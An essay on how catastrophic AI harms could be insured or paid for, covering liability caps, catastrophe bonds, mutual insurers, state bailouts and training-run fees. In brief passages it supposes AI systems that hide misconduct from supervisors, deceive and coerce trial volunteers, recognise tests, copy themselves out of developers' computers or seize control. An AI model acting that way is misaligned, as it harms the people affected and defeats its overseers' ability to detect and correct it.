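Anthropic warned investors that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Insurers' surplus, their assets minus what they owe, gives a rough measure of that capacity. Trout puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion. Hurricane Katrina, long ranked as the costliest insured event, cost insurers between $65 billion and $105 billion in recent prices, depending on what is counted.

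| Loss | Amount | Compared with American insurers' surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Most cover that any one company buys | $20 billion | 2% |
| Insured losses from Katrina | $65–105 billion | 6–10% |
| Attack that kills 50,000 | $500 billion | 45% |
| Pandemic with a million deaths | $10 trillion | 9 times as much |

The surplus also backs the policies on every insured home, car and factory in the country. Trout uses the premiums insurers collect to estimate that they have promised to pay as much as $30–45 trillion in total, or roughly 30 to 40 times their surplus. They can safely do this because houses don't all burn down in the same year. If insurers spent 45% of their surplus on one AI attack, they would have much less left to pay claims from the next hurricane.

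Private insurance can cover smaller losses. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which S&P Global cites as an example of how large AI claims can be, is well under a tenth of the most cover a company can buy. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could bear, with some strain, a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, but they expect almost no private cover above that level. They also think insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of explicit AI cover by 2030 if they pooled data and agreed on standards.

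### No legal duty to insure

No law in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union appears to require frontier developers to insure against the harm their models might cause. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. These laws may make accidents less likely, but they don't ensure that a developer could pay for the damage.

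The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks, but doesn't require proof of funds. In 2020 the European Parliament called for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI. The European Commission left this out of the liability law it proposed in 2022, and later withdrew the proposal. A revised directive on product liability, due to apply from 9 December 2026, lets people harmed by defective software claim damages without proving that the maker was careless, but doesn't require the maker to insure. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that lawmakers should introduce compulsory cover.

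### Capped liability with compulsory cover

In 2024 Trout proposed a scheme modelled on American nuclear insurance. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure or the target, such as a power grid. The developer would be strictly liable, and nobody else would be liable. The law would cap the developer's liability in return, and would require it to carry insurance.

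Suppose a business uses an AI agent built on a developer's model, and the agent shuts down a power grid, causing $300 billion of damage. Under ordinary law, the victims might sue the business, the developer and a cloud computing company, so all three would want insurance against the same event. Under Trout's proposal, only the developer would need insurance, so insurers could concentrate their money on one policy. If the cap were $200 billion, the insurers and the developer would pay up to that amount. A government scheme, if one existed, would cover the other $100 billion. Otherwise, the victims would bear that loss.

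Trout argues that a cap far above a figure like $200 billion would probably make developers do less without making them more careful. That is doubtful for precautions that limit the size of a disaster, because they save the developer money only if they bring the harm below the cap.

The $200 billion cap also looks low now. Trout wanted the cap to be well above what developers could pay, so that it would not reduce the damages they paid. Anthropic could now pay about $245 billion from its own funds, so the cap would protect it from damages it could afford. A fixed cap would need frequent revision in an industry that grows this fast.

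Compulsory insurance in Trout's scheme is also meant to counter developers' optimism. The developers that win the race may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, because more cautious rivals hold back. An optimistic founder can ignore a lawsuit that may never come, but has to pay a premium every year.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers do the same. For $100 million of cover, the bond would work as follows:

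1. The developer, called the sponsor, sets up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to issue the bond.
2. Investors buy $100 million of bonds, and the vehicle keeps their money in safe assets as collateral.
3. The developer pays the investors a yearly fee, called a coupon.
4. If an agreed trigger event happens, the vehicle releases some or all of the collateral to pay for the harm, and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get their money back when the bond ends.

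The proposal guesses that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year, the equivalent of losing all of it once in fifty years. Because the risk is new and uncertain, they would want several times that on top:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

The developer would therefore pay $10 million to $14 million a year for its $100 million of cover. Five developers spending $10 million each would support about $350 million to $500 million of collateral in total. The market might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would cover only 1% of the loss from the attack that kills 50,000, and investors owe nothing beyond the collateral.

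Choosing what triggers a catastrophe bond's payout is difficult. If the bond pays when a court awards damages, the payment is likely to be accurate but may take years. If it pays when the whole industry's AI losses pass a certain total, nobody has to prove which developer was to blame, but a careless developer gains as much as a careful one. The bond could also pay after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources by itself. This would be fast, and it could make investors care about near misses, because they might lose money before anyone was hurt. But the measurement would have to reliably distinguish a catastrophe from an unusual but harmless event. One compromise is to set the money aside when the measured event happens and release it after a court confirms liability.

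The proposal would reward safety by tying each developer's coupon to an independent safety rating. At first, the sums would be too small for this to matter much. If a bad rating added 5 percentage points to the coupon on $100 million of bonds, the developer would pay an extra $5 million a year, which is trivial for a company with $245 billion. The developer might mind the embarrassment of a published bad rating more than the extra payment.

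Trout and colleagues are lukewarm about catastrophe bonds, which supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. Investors know far less than developers about what a model might do, so someone still has to inspect the developer before the bond can be priced sensibly. Investors might also demand higher returns because an AI disaster would probably hurt their technology shares too. AI Frontiers suggests that they could hedge by betting against those shares. It also argues that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed.

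### A mutual insurer

A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Dattani, Trout and Kvist (2026) propose one for frontier developers in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and fund shared safety research. They prefer this to relying on the courts, because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if more developers buy insurance.

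Advocates of AI insurance have a favourite precedent in the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. Trout, Dattani and Kvist recount in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that the mutual encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment.

A fire mutual, however, spreads its losses over many houses, while an AI mutual might have only five members. Suppose each of 1,000 houses has a 1% chance of burning down in a year. About ten will burn, and each owner will pay close to 1% of the value of a house every year. Now suppose each of five developers has an independent 1% chance of a $100 billion accident. In about 95% of years nothing happens, and in nearly all the others one accident costs each member $20 billion. Premiums that matched the average loss would bring in $5 billion a year and take twenty years to raise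 $100 billion. The mutual would therefore have to rely mostly on its members' promises to pay after an accident, as the second layer of nuclear insurance does.

Trout and colleagues want the mutual to use ordinary insurers' expertise but don't expect those insurers to supply most of the money. They leave the mutual's size to later work. If a member's accident cost more than the mutual could raise, the member would owe the rest.

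### Joint liability

Friedman would make all frontier developers liable for catastrophic damages that one of them can't pay. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurers, which share the cost of unpaid claims when one of them fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, according to a formula based on measures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

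If a developer owed $500 billion and ran out of money after paying $245 billion, the other developers would owe the remaining $255 billion. One with a 40% share would pay $102 billion. One with a 1% share would pay $2.55 billion, which could bankrupt a small developer like Cohere. If it did, the remaining developers or the victims would have to bear its share.

The formula would give developers a strong reason to care about their rivals' safety. If a rival had a 1% annual chance of causing this disaster, the developer with the 40% share could save an expected $510 million a year by halving that chance, so it might give its safety tools away. Friedman also suggests exempting safety agreements between developers from competition law. But a developer would struggle to monitor a rival that guards its models as trade secrets, and it could not control foreign companies or people who retrain published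 weights.

The simplest way to limit moral hazard is to make the responsible developer spend everything it has before the other developers contribute. Friedman warns that bankruptcy might interrupt valuable safety research or let a less scrupulous company buy the assets. The other developers could instead start paying once damages exceed a fixed sum, and treat the money as a loan. The arrangement depends on courts finding the responsible developer liable, which they may not do under current law.

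| Proposal | Who pays | Up to what sum | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped liability | The developer and its insurers | The cap, perhaps $200 billion | The state or the victims |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | $350–500 million at first | The developer, while it has money |
| Mutual | All members | What they have paid in or promised | The developer, while it has money |
| Joint liability | The developer, then its rivals | Everything they can pay | The state or the victims |

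### When insurers make their customers safer

Each proposal except joint liability moves some of the loss away from the developer, which could make it less careful. Trout argued in December 2025 that insurance reduces harm despite this only if two conditions hold. First, the insurer's customers must be taking too little care to begin with, perhaps because they can't pay for the harm, face fierce competition, expect a government rescue or are overconfident. Second, the insurer must be able to change what they do and must profit from doing so. Both depend on the customers, the type of risk, the type of insurer and the structure of the market.

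Insurers often want their customers to be safer. LawAI, a research institute, explains that lower risks let insurers sell cheaper policies to more people, and that preventing accidents during a policy saves them money. Competition can weaken this incentive, since a strict insurer may lose customers to a lax one. Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual.

Trout concludes that insurers could do a lot of good in frontier AI but probably won't unless governments intervene. An accident at one developer would damage them all, yet the race for market share discourages each from being careful. Trout recommends a narrow mandate requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes that harm outsiders. Developers could not meet it with a "pure captive", an insurer owned by the one company it covers. A broad mandate for small accidents and faulty products would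 achieve less, because customers already punish a developer whose product doesn't work.

I find this persuasive about the market but much less so about the risk. Like nuclear insurers, the mutual would have very few claims to learn from, and AI changes during the life of a policy. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. By December, an insurer that set a premium in January would be covering agents that could complete tasks about eight times as long. Trout and colleagues want insurers to test models repeatedly instead of relying on past claims, but this would help less if models recognised the tests.

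### Above the limit

An insurer's coverage limit affects which risks it works to reduce. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $20 billion and can afford only one of two projects. The first would cut the annual chance of a $20 billion cyberattack from 2% to 1%. The second would cut the annual chance of a $2 trillion pandemic from 0.2% to 0.1%.

| Project | Insurer saves each year | Society saves each year |
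|---|---|---|
| Fewer cyberattacks | $200 million | $200 million |
| Fewer pandemics | $20 million | $2 billion |

The insurer would choose the first project, even though the second would be better for society. Raising the limit to $200 billion would make the two equally valuable to the insurer, but no private insurer could offer that much.

Trout concedes that nobody can insure against extinction, but expects that preventing smaller catastrophes will also prevent existential ones to the extent that the two are correlated. Thieves could use the same security flaw to steal a model for fraud or for building a weapon. Controls that stop an AI system from copying itself out of a developer's computers would help whether the system would otherwise have stolen money or done something far worse. An insurer that demanded better security to protect its own $20 billion would therefore reduce the risk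 of both kinds of catastrophe.

How much this helps depends on how many causes insured accidents share with extinction. If insurers halved the risk from every cause of insured accidents, and 30% of a 1% extinction risk came from those same causes, the extinction risk would fall to 0.85%. That would be a large benefit from insurers who were only protecting their own money. But most of the danger would remain, and it might include the part that is hardest to detect. A model that behaved well until it could take control would cause no claims beforehand, so insurers might even lower its developer's premium. Trout accepts in an earlier paper that insurance can't fully replace regulation.

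### When every developer fails at once

Firms that share a model can't cover one another's losses, and Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. Using several suppliers may not solve this, because losses can spread even between companies with different AI providers, according to research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that Rosanes (2026) describes in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*.

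A mutual or joint liability scheme has the same weakness as the reactor owners' promises, because its money comes from the industry it covers. Suppose the four developers that didn't cause an accident could normally raise $50 billion each, or $200 billion in total. If the public turned against AI or governments shut down similar models, and the developers' ability to pay fell by 90%, they could raise only $20 billion. Catastrophe bonds avoid this problem because the collateral is held in safe assets from the start, but investors are unlikely to lock up anything like $200 billion.

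Insurers could also withdraw after the first disaster, when developers and their customers would most want cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies. Banks had made that cover a condition of their loans, so major building projects stopped and airlines could not fly until the federal government intervened.

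## The state as the last bearer of losses

The federal government could revive terrorism cover because it has powers that no insurer has. It can tax people who had no part in a loss, including people not yet born, and borrow against those taxes for decades. Its central bank can create money. People therefore believe its guarantees when they no longer believe anyone else's. A backstop is a promise, stated or implied, that the state will bear losses too large for private parties. Governments have the most practice providing backstops in banking crises.

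### Bank rescues

The simplest help a state can give is a loan. In March 2023 the Swiss National Bank lent Credit Suisse 168 billion francs, about a fifth of Switzerland's yearly output (Laeven and Valencia 2026, *Systemic Banking Crises Database*). A central bank can lend this much within days because it creates the money. The state also guaranteed UBS, which took over Credit Suisse, against up to 9 billion francs of losses, but spent nothing on restructuring.

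A loan doesn't rescue a bank whose assets are worth less than its debts, because someone still has to absorb the loss. In 2008 governments absorbed losses by buying banks' shares, guaranteeing their debts and taking over bad loans. *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (Lucas, 2019) estimates that the American rescues cost about $500 billion, or 3.5% of the country's output in 2009, and that the rescued firms' unsecured creditors gained most. Laeven and Valencia put the cost at 4.5%, but they don't subtract the money the government recovered, and they leave out guarantees that were never called on.

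Leaving out guarantees can make a rescue look cheaper than it was. Suppose a government guarantees $100 billion of loans that have a 5% chance of losing $40 billion. It will most likely pay nothing, but its expected cost is $2 billion. A private guarantor would charge more than that because the loss would probably come in a crisis. Lucas (2024), in *How Much Do Guarantees and Bailouts Cost the Government?*, argues that governments still under-report such costs.

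Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion, nearly a quarter of its deposits, on the day before it failed in March 2023. American deposit insurance covers at most $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and about 90% of the money at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which failed two days later, was uninsured. The law normally requires the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to close a bank in the cheapest way, which would have left those depositors with losses. The Treasury Secretary can waive that rule to protect the financial system after consulting the president, if two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board recommend it.

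The Treasury did so for both banks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026), the banks had about $231 billion of uninsured deposits, and guaranteeing them cost the FDIC an estimated $16.7 billion, or 7 cents per dollar. Shareholders and bondholders got no protection. The FDIC then charged the $16.7 billion to 110 banks that held large uninsured deposits. Taxpayers avoided paying for the rescue only because there were still plenty of solvent banks to cover it.

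### A banking system nine times the size of the economy

The assets of Iceland's three largest banks grew from about one year of the country's output in 1998 to nine times that in 2008, and then all three banks failed within a week. Giving them new capital worth 8% of their assets would have taken 72% of a year's output. Much of their debt was also in foreign currencies, which Iceland's central bank couldn't create.

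When Iceland's banks failed, the government survived losses far larger than it could afford by protecting domestic depositors but not foreign creditors. *The Rise, Fall, and Resurrection of Iceland* (Benediktsdóttir, Eggertsson and Þórarinsson, 2017) describes how the government moved domestic deposits and loans into new banks, which it helped to fund, and left foreign creditors with claims on the old ones. Laeven and Valencia put the cost before recoveries at 37.6% of yearly output. Most of the money was recovered, and Benediktsdóttir and colleagues estimate a final cost of about 5%. Output still fell by 10%, and households' disposable income by about 20%.

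### Terrorism and Fukushima

Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002. Insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, and the Treasury shares the largest losses. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* sets out the steps:

1. The Treasury certifies an attack that caused more than $5 million of losses.
2. Insured losses for the year, across all insurers, pass $200 million.
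3. Each insurer pays claims up to 20% of its premiums from the types of insurance the programme covers.
4. The Treasury pays 80% of that insurer's claims above this deductible.
5. Once total insured losses pass $100 billion, neither the Treasury nor the insurers owe any more.

Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion in such premiums and receives $700 million of claims after an attack. It pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, so it bears $300 million and the Treasury bears $400 million. Unless losses are very large, the Treasury must later recover much or all of its spending through surcharges on commercial insurance.

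Congress has gradually moved more of the risk to insurers. Their deductible was only 7% of premiums in 2003, according to the congressional watchdog GAO. That trend may be over. Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026) reports that the House voted 373 to 15 in June to extend the programme from the end of 2027 to 2034. Committee members had earlier voted 49 to 2 against an amendment that would have cut the Treasury's share to 70%, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*.

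The cap matters because some attacks could cost much more than $100 billion. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) cites a modelled attack on nuclear power plants with losses above $240 billion. The programme is also a poor fit for AI accidents, because the law defines terrorism as an act by people who want to coerce the public or influence the government. The programme might pay if terrorists used a model to shut down a power grid, but not if the model did it unprompted.

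Carpenter and colleagues want to copy a different part of the programme, a yearly exercise in which the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and insurers must estimate what they and the government would owe. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a cargo plane over data centres in Virginia and disable a large cloud provider with malware. The whole programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. A similar exercise for AI would at least give the government a rough estimate of what it might have to pay. It would be least useful for the worst cases, since insurers can estimate property damage and disability claims but have no method for pricing a permanent loss of control.

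Japan had to improvise a state backstop after the meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011. The law made the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), liable for damage without limit, but required only ¥120 billion of cover for the site. TEPCO couldn't pay its victims, so the government set up a fund to supply the money, which TEPCO and other nuclear companies are repaying over decades. In 2012 the government also put ¥1 trillion into TEPCO and took control of it. By 2023 the government's estimate for compensation, clean-up and dismantling the plant had reached ¥23.4 trillion (about $160 billion), nearly 200 times the required cover but only about 4% of Japan's yearly output.

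In all three schemes, the state pays quickly and then recovers the money from an industry that is still in business. AI developers might no longer be in business after a disaster.

### Three harms

American output is roughly $30 trillion a year. The table shows how the American government's powers would apply to a cyberattack that costs $50 billion, a pandemic that costs $5 trillion, and extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

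| Power | $50 billion | $5 trillion | Extinction or permanent loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create and lend money | Keeps sound firms paying their bills | The same, with a risk of inflation | No use |
| Guarantee debts | Can stop a panic | Can stop a panic, but not the disease | No one left to honour it |
| Inject capital | Can rescue an insurer or a developer | Can rescue many firms, at great cost | No use |
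| Spread the loss over taxpayers | About 0.2% of a year's output | About 17% of a year's output | No taxpayers, or none who control the treasury |

The first harm, at $50 billion, is a tenth of what Lucas estimates the 2008 rescues cost. The state may not need to pay at all, since Anthropic could cover that amount from its own funds. But if a small company with a retrained open model caused the damage, the victims could turn only to the state.

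A $5 trillion loss would be very large, but it has precedents. The median banking crisis in a rich country cost its government 6.7% of yearly output, by Laeven and Valencia's count, and Ireland's cost 37.6%. Congress approved about $4.6 trillion in Covid-19 relief. Borrowing $5 trillion at 4% would cost $200 billion a year in interest, which the United States could probably afford, although its debt is already about as large as its yearly output. Britain would find it much harder, because $5 trillion is more than it produces in a year.

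Absorbing the losses from an AI catastrophe would be harder for a state than rescuing banks. A government that rescues a bank usually gets shares or loans it can sell later, which is how Iceland recovered most of its money. Pandemic spending leaves it with no such assets, and its tax revenue falls while its spending rises. Money alone also can't replace what has been destroyed. If an attack destroyed thousands of large electrical transformers, the central bank could within minutes create enough money to replace them, but factories might need years to build new ones.

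In the third case, the state is in the same position as a bankrupt developer. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that governments are "also judgment-proof" when the risk is existential. A finance ministry that considered only its future costs would therefore have a reason to prevent the $5 trillion pandemic but none to prevent extinction, because it would pay nothing afterward. Ministers have other reasons to care about extinction, but these don't appear in a budget forecast.

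### Paying for harm and containing it

Mehta points out that AI has no lender of last resort. A central bank can supply the financial system with money when banks' buffers fail, but nobody has an equivalent tool once a misaligned AI system has spread. Fear drives a bank run, so a believable promise to pay depositors removes the cause. A government promise can't stop a model that copies itself from one computer to another, just as it can't stop a virus.

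The closest equivalent for AI is the state's role as an emergency responder, which is separate from paying for losses. The state might disconnect networks, order a data centre to shut down, or distribute vaccines. If an AI agent broke into 1,000 computers that each cost $10,000 to repair, and the number of affected computers doubled every day, the total repair cost would start at $10 million and double daily.

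| Day the state stops it | Computers affected | Repair cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32,000 | $320 million |
| 10 | About 1 million | $10 billion |
| 15 | About 33 million | $330 billion |

A government with a $320 billion fund and no plan would do worse here than one that had no fund but could act by day 5. Officials could also prevent a loss that no government could compensate for if they shut down an escaped AI system before it took permanent control.

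Few governments seem ready for this. Carpenter and colleagues quote a RAND report's conclusion, based on exercises that simulated a loss of control (LOC), that governments and others "lack a common framework to analyse and respond to LOC risks". America's Super Intelligence Force has so far told developers to report incidents and repair the harm themselves. That is reasonable for a leak of customer data, but a developer has no legal power to disconnect other companies' computers.

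The state also needs working institutions to respond. Officials must notice the problem, trust their information and reach people who will carry out their orders. An AI system that could hide its activity or disrupt communications would undermine those conditions first. A cyberattack on hospitals and power companies during a pandemic could also undermine them, even if no AI system were trying to take control. The state is therefore most able to respond early on, when officials have the least evidence that a response is needed.

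### Expecting a rescue

In October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the federal government would end up insuring AI companies as it does nuclear power (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). Altman replied that the government is in effect the insurer of last resort for anything "sufficiently huge", and that he expected this to be true of AI. But he added, "I don't want them writing our insurance policies."

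The remark attracted more attention a few weeks later, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government guarantee could help finance the company's computing. She soon withdrew the suggestion. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad business decisions. He did say that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. His earlier remark, he wrote, had been about a catastrophe that only a government could deal with, such as a large cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

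Altman was right to distinguish guarantees for data-centre loans from government help after a disaster. A loan guarantee protects investors from a commercial failure, and the government could refuse it. Trout argues that governments can't credibly promise to refuse help to victims of a major disaster, or to let a critical industry collapse. If so, the American government is already exposed to some of the losses that AI developers might cause or suffer. If it declined to sell insurance, as Altman prefers, it would keep that exposure without collecting premiums or setting conditions.

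The expectation of a bailout creates moral hazard even if the state never promised one. Suppose a developer borrows $100 billion, and lenders see a 3% chance each year that an accident will make the loans worthless. They would charge about $3 billion a year for that risk. If they think the government would repay them in two cases out of three, they would charge only about $1 billion, and the developer would have another $2 billion a year to spend on larger models.

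That discount is just as large if the lenders are wrong. Iceland's banks collected about €10 billion of internet deposits in Britain and the Netherlands, nearly as much as Iceland's annual output. Many savers thought insurance protected them. Iceland's deposit guarantee fund could never have paid them all, but their confidence in it still let the banks raise money cheaply and lend it recklessly.

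A state guarantee doesn't reduce anyone's fear of extinction, since nobody expects to collect afterwards. But the same training run can risk both ordinary accidents and permanent disaster. If lenders expect a state rescue after an ordinary accident, they will fund more such runs on easier terms. The state would then be subsidising the risk of a disaster whose losses it couldn't cover.

Governments can limit the moral hazard of a bailout by choosing whom to rescue. The Congressional Research Service thinks the 2023 guarantee made large depositors less likely to monitor their banks, but that bondholders at other banks still had a reason to monitor theirs, because regulators had not protected bondholders at the banks that failed. An AI rescue could likewise pay victims and let the developer's shareholders and lenders lose everything. Paying victims should also harm incentives less than rescuing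 depositors did, because depositors choose their bank, while most victims of a pandemic would have had no dealings with the developer. This rule would be hard to keep if hospitals and banks depended on the developer's models. Japan kept TEPCO in business partly because the company supplied Tokyo's electricity.

### Harm in other countries

When Iceland's bank Landsbanki failed, the British and Dutch authorities arranged to pay its savers in their countries from their own deposit insurance schemes. Under European rules, Iceland's guarantee fund was supposed to pay each saver at least €20,000, but it didn't. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which enforces those rules in Iceland, took the country to court and lost. In 2013 the EFTA Court's *Application of the EFTA Surveillance Authority in the Case of Icesave Dismissed* announced that the rules didn't oblige a state to ensure payment in a crisis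 of that size. Iceland had protected its domestic savers by moving their money into a new bank.

Those savers at least had a written promise and two rich governments behind them. Suppose an American developer's model causes $5 trillion of damage, four-fifths of it abroad. The developer pays $245 billion and goes bankrupt. Congress might compensate Americans for the $1 trillion lost at home, but no law would make it pay the other $4 trillion, and voters would probably object if it tried. Foreign victims would depend on their own governments, many of which couldn't borrow enough. Laeven and Valencia find that even in banking crises, poorer countries guarantee their banks' debts less often than rich ones do, possibly because they have weaker institutions and less room to borrow.

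A government's emergency powers also end at its border. The American government could order a data centre in Virginia to shut down, but if a copy of the model were running abroad, it would have to ask the government there to shut it down.

States have accepted responsibility for dangerous technology in at least one case. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches a space object is liable for damage the object does on the ground, even if a private company built it and nobody was careless. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to pay C$3 million. No similar treaty makes a country liable for the harm its AI developers do abroad.

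## Charging for catastrophe before it happens

Damages, insurance payouts and state rescues all come after the harm, so they are no use if it destroys whoever would pay or collect them. But bank capital also deters risk-taking, and deterrence doesn't need a payment afterwards. Police fine drivers for speeding whether or not they hit anyone, for example, and the fines make people slow down.

An ex ante charge is a payment for creating a risk, collected whether or not the harm occurs. Suppose a training run has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million. If the developer had to pay $10 million before starting the run, but only $5 million if it halved the risk, it would have as much reason to reduce the risk as a company that could pay for the whole catastrophe. The charge would do little for the victims if the catastrophe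 happened anyway, so it could replace capital only as a deterrent.

### Research on dangerous viruses

One detailed plan for such a charge came out of a dispute over bird flu research. In 2012 several research groups made strains of the H5N1 virus that could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters expected the work to help with surveillance and vaccines, while opponents feared that an accident or an attacker could start a pandemic. The US government stopped funding such experiments and commissioned a study of their risks and benefits. The consultants quantified the risk of an accident but not the benefits, which they could only describe.

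*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) suggested a way to decide whether to fund risky research without putting a number on its benefits. Someone independent would estimate the expected harm from an experiment, and the grant would have to cover it. If a $1 million project has a one in ten million chance of starting a pandemic that kills a million people, and each death is valued at $10 million, the expected harm is $1 million and the project's full cost is $2 million. The scientists who award grants would then decide, as they already do, whether the research is worth its price. A lab that could do the same work with a tenth of the risk would save $900,000.

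The price could come from compulsory insurance. Insurers have a reason to set it accurately because their own money is at stake. But in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016) pointed out that a bad pandemic could bankrupt even the largest reinsurers, and that the market might be too small to repay the cost of modelling the risk. They suggested capping the labs' liability. Insurance also depends on proving who was liable. Badly maintained drains at Pirbright in England led to a foot-and-mouth outbreak in 2007, but prosecutors couldn't seek damages because they couldn't show that any particular party had been negligent.

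Alternatively, a public body could estimate the risk and charge the lab directly. The money would most naturally go to the agencies that would respond to a pandemic. This method also covers research that a terrorist might misuse, even if nobody could trace the attack to the lab. But officials lose nothing by getting the price wrong, and politicians may pressure them.

### Damages for a near-catastrophe

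Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would use the courts instead. When an AI system causes modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to the ordinary compensation. The developer would then pay for risking a catastrophe before one happens, because afterwards there may be no court to order payment.

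In his example, a developer deploys an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred people suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the hundred victims receives another $20 million.

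That award is probably too small. The developer pays it only if the drug-trial accident happens, so $2 billion matches the expected harm only if the accident was certain. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe, H the harm it would do, and q the probability of the lesser accident. On average the developer pays q × the award, and this should equal p × H. Therefore:

punitive award = (p × H) / q

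If the drug-trial accident had a 1% chance of happening, the award should have been $200 billion.

For a catastrophe valued at $10 trillion, the formula gives very different results depending on the catastrophe's probability. In both cases below, the lesser accident had a 1% chance of happening.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Punitive award |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | $10 million | $1 billion |
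| One in 10,000 | $1 billion | $100 billion |

A large developer could pay $1 billion, less than Anthropic's copyright settlement. An award of $100 billion is about ten times the largest insurance policies, by Weil's estimate on AXRP. Anthropic might be able to pay it out of its $245 billion, but Mistral or Cohere certainly couldn't. A developer with assets of $20 billion would expect to pay 1% of that, or $200 million, for a risk that costs society $1 billion. It would again be judgment-proof, like the firm in Shavell's model, even though the catastrophe had not happened. If the chance of catastrophe were one in 1,000, the award would be $1 trillion, and probably no start-up could pay it.

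### Fees for training runs

Trout doubts that punitive damages would make developers much safer, because a company facing large but unpredictable awards might decide that good lawyers are a better investment than safety research. Trout would instead require developers to buy indemnity from the government. They would pay a fee for each training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power, and the government would take on the uninsurable risk.

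The fee would equal the expected harm, so a developer would pay $1 billion for a one in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. That is a hundredth of the punitive award for the same risk, because every developer that takes the risk would pay the fee, while only the one in a hundred that has an accident would pay the award. Developers would also have to pay the fee before training a model, whereas the prospect of damages doesn't prevent a developer that couldn't pay them from training one.

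To set the fee, an agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would estimate how much harm various disasters would do. It would then survey experts, including developers, on how likely each disaster was for a model trained with a given amount of computing. Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee and making sure that most respondents are independent.

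The survey would also pay experts for honest answers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will answer, and the payment is higher for answers that are more common than predicted. If the experts expect 15% of their colleagues to put the risk above one in 10,000, but 30% do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. The method depends on the idea that people who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than other people expect, so each expert expects to earn the most by answering truthfully.

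Trout would spend the fees on safety research, which all developers need but each would prefer a rival to pay for. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with more backers. Under the usual formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project that gets $1 million from one developer receives no top-up, while one that gets $250,000 from each of four developers receives $3 million from the government, for a total of $4 million. Two developers could exploit this by agreeing to back each other's projects, so the scheme would need rules against collusion.

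Trout criticises an old nuclear indemnity fee that depended only on a plant's power output, because once an owner had built the plant, taking more care didn't reduce the fee. A fee based only on computing would have the same problem, since a careful AI developer would pay as much as a careless one that used the same amount. Weil told AXRP that this is why he prefers liability to a tax. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but one model can be much more dangerous than another of the same size. Trout does mention individual fees, which would help if the experts knew enough about each developer's precautions.

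### Insurers and imaginary disasters

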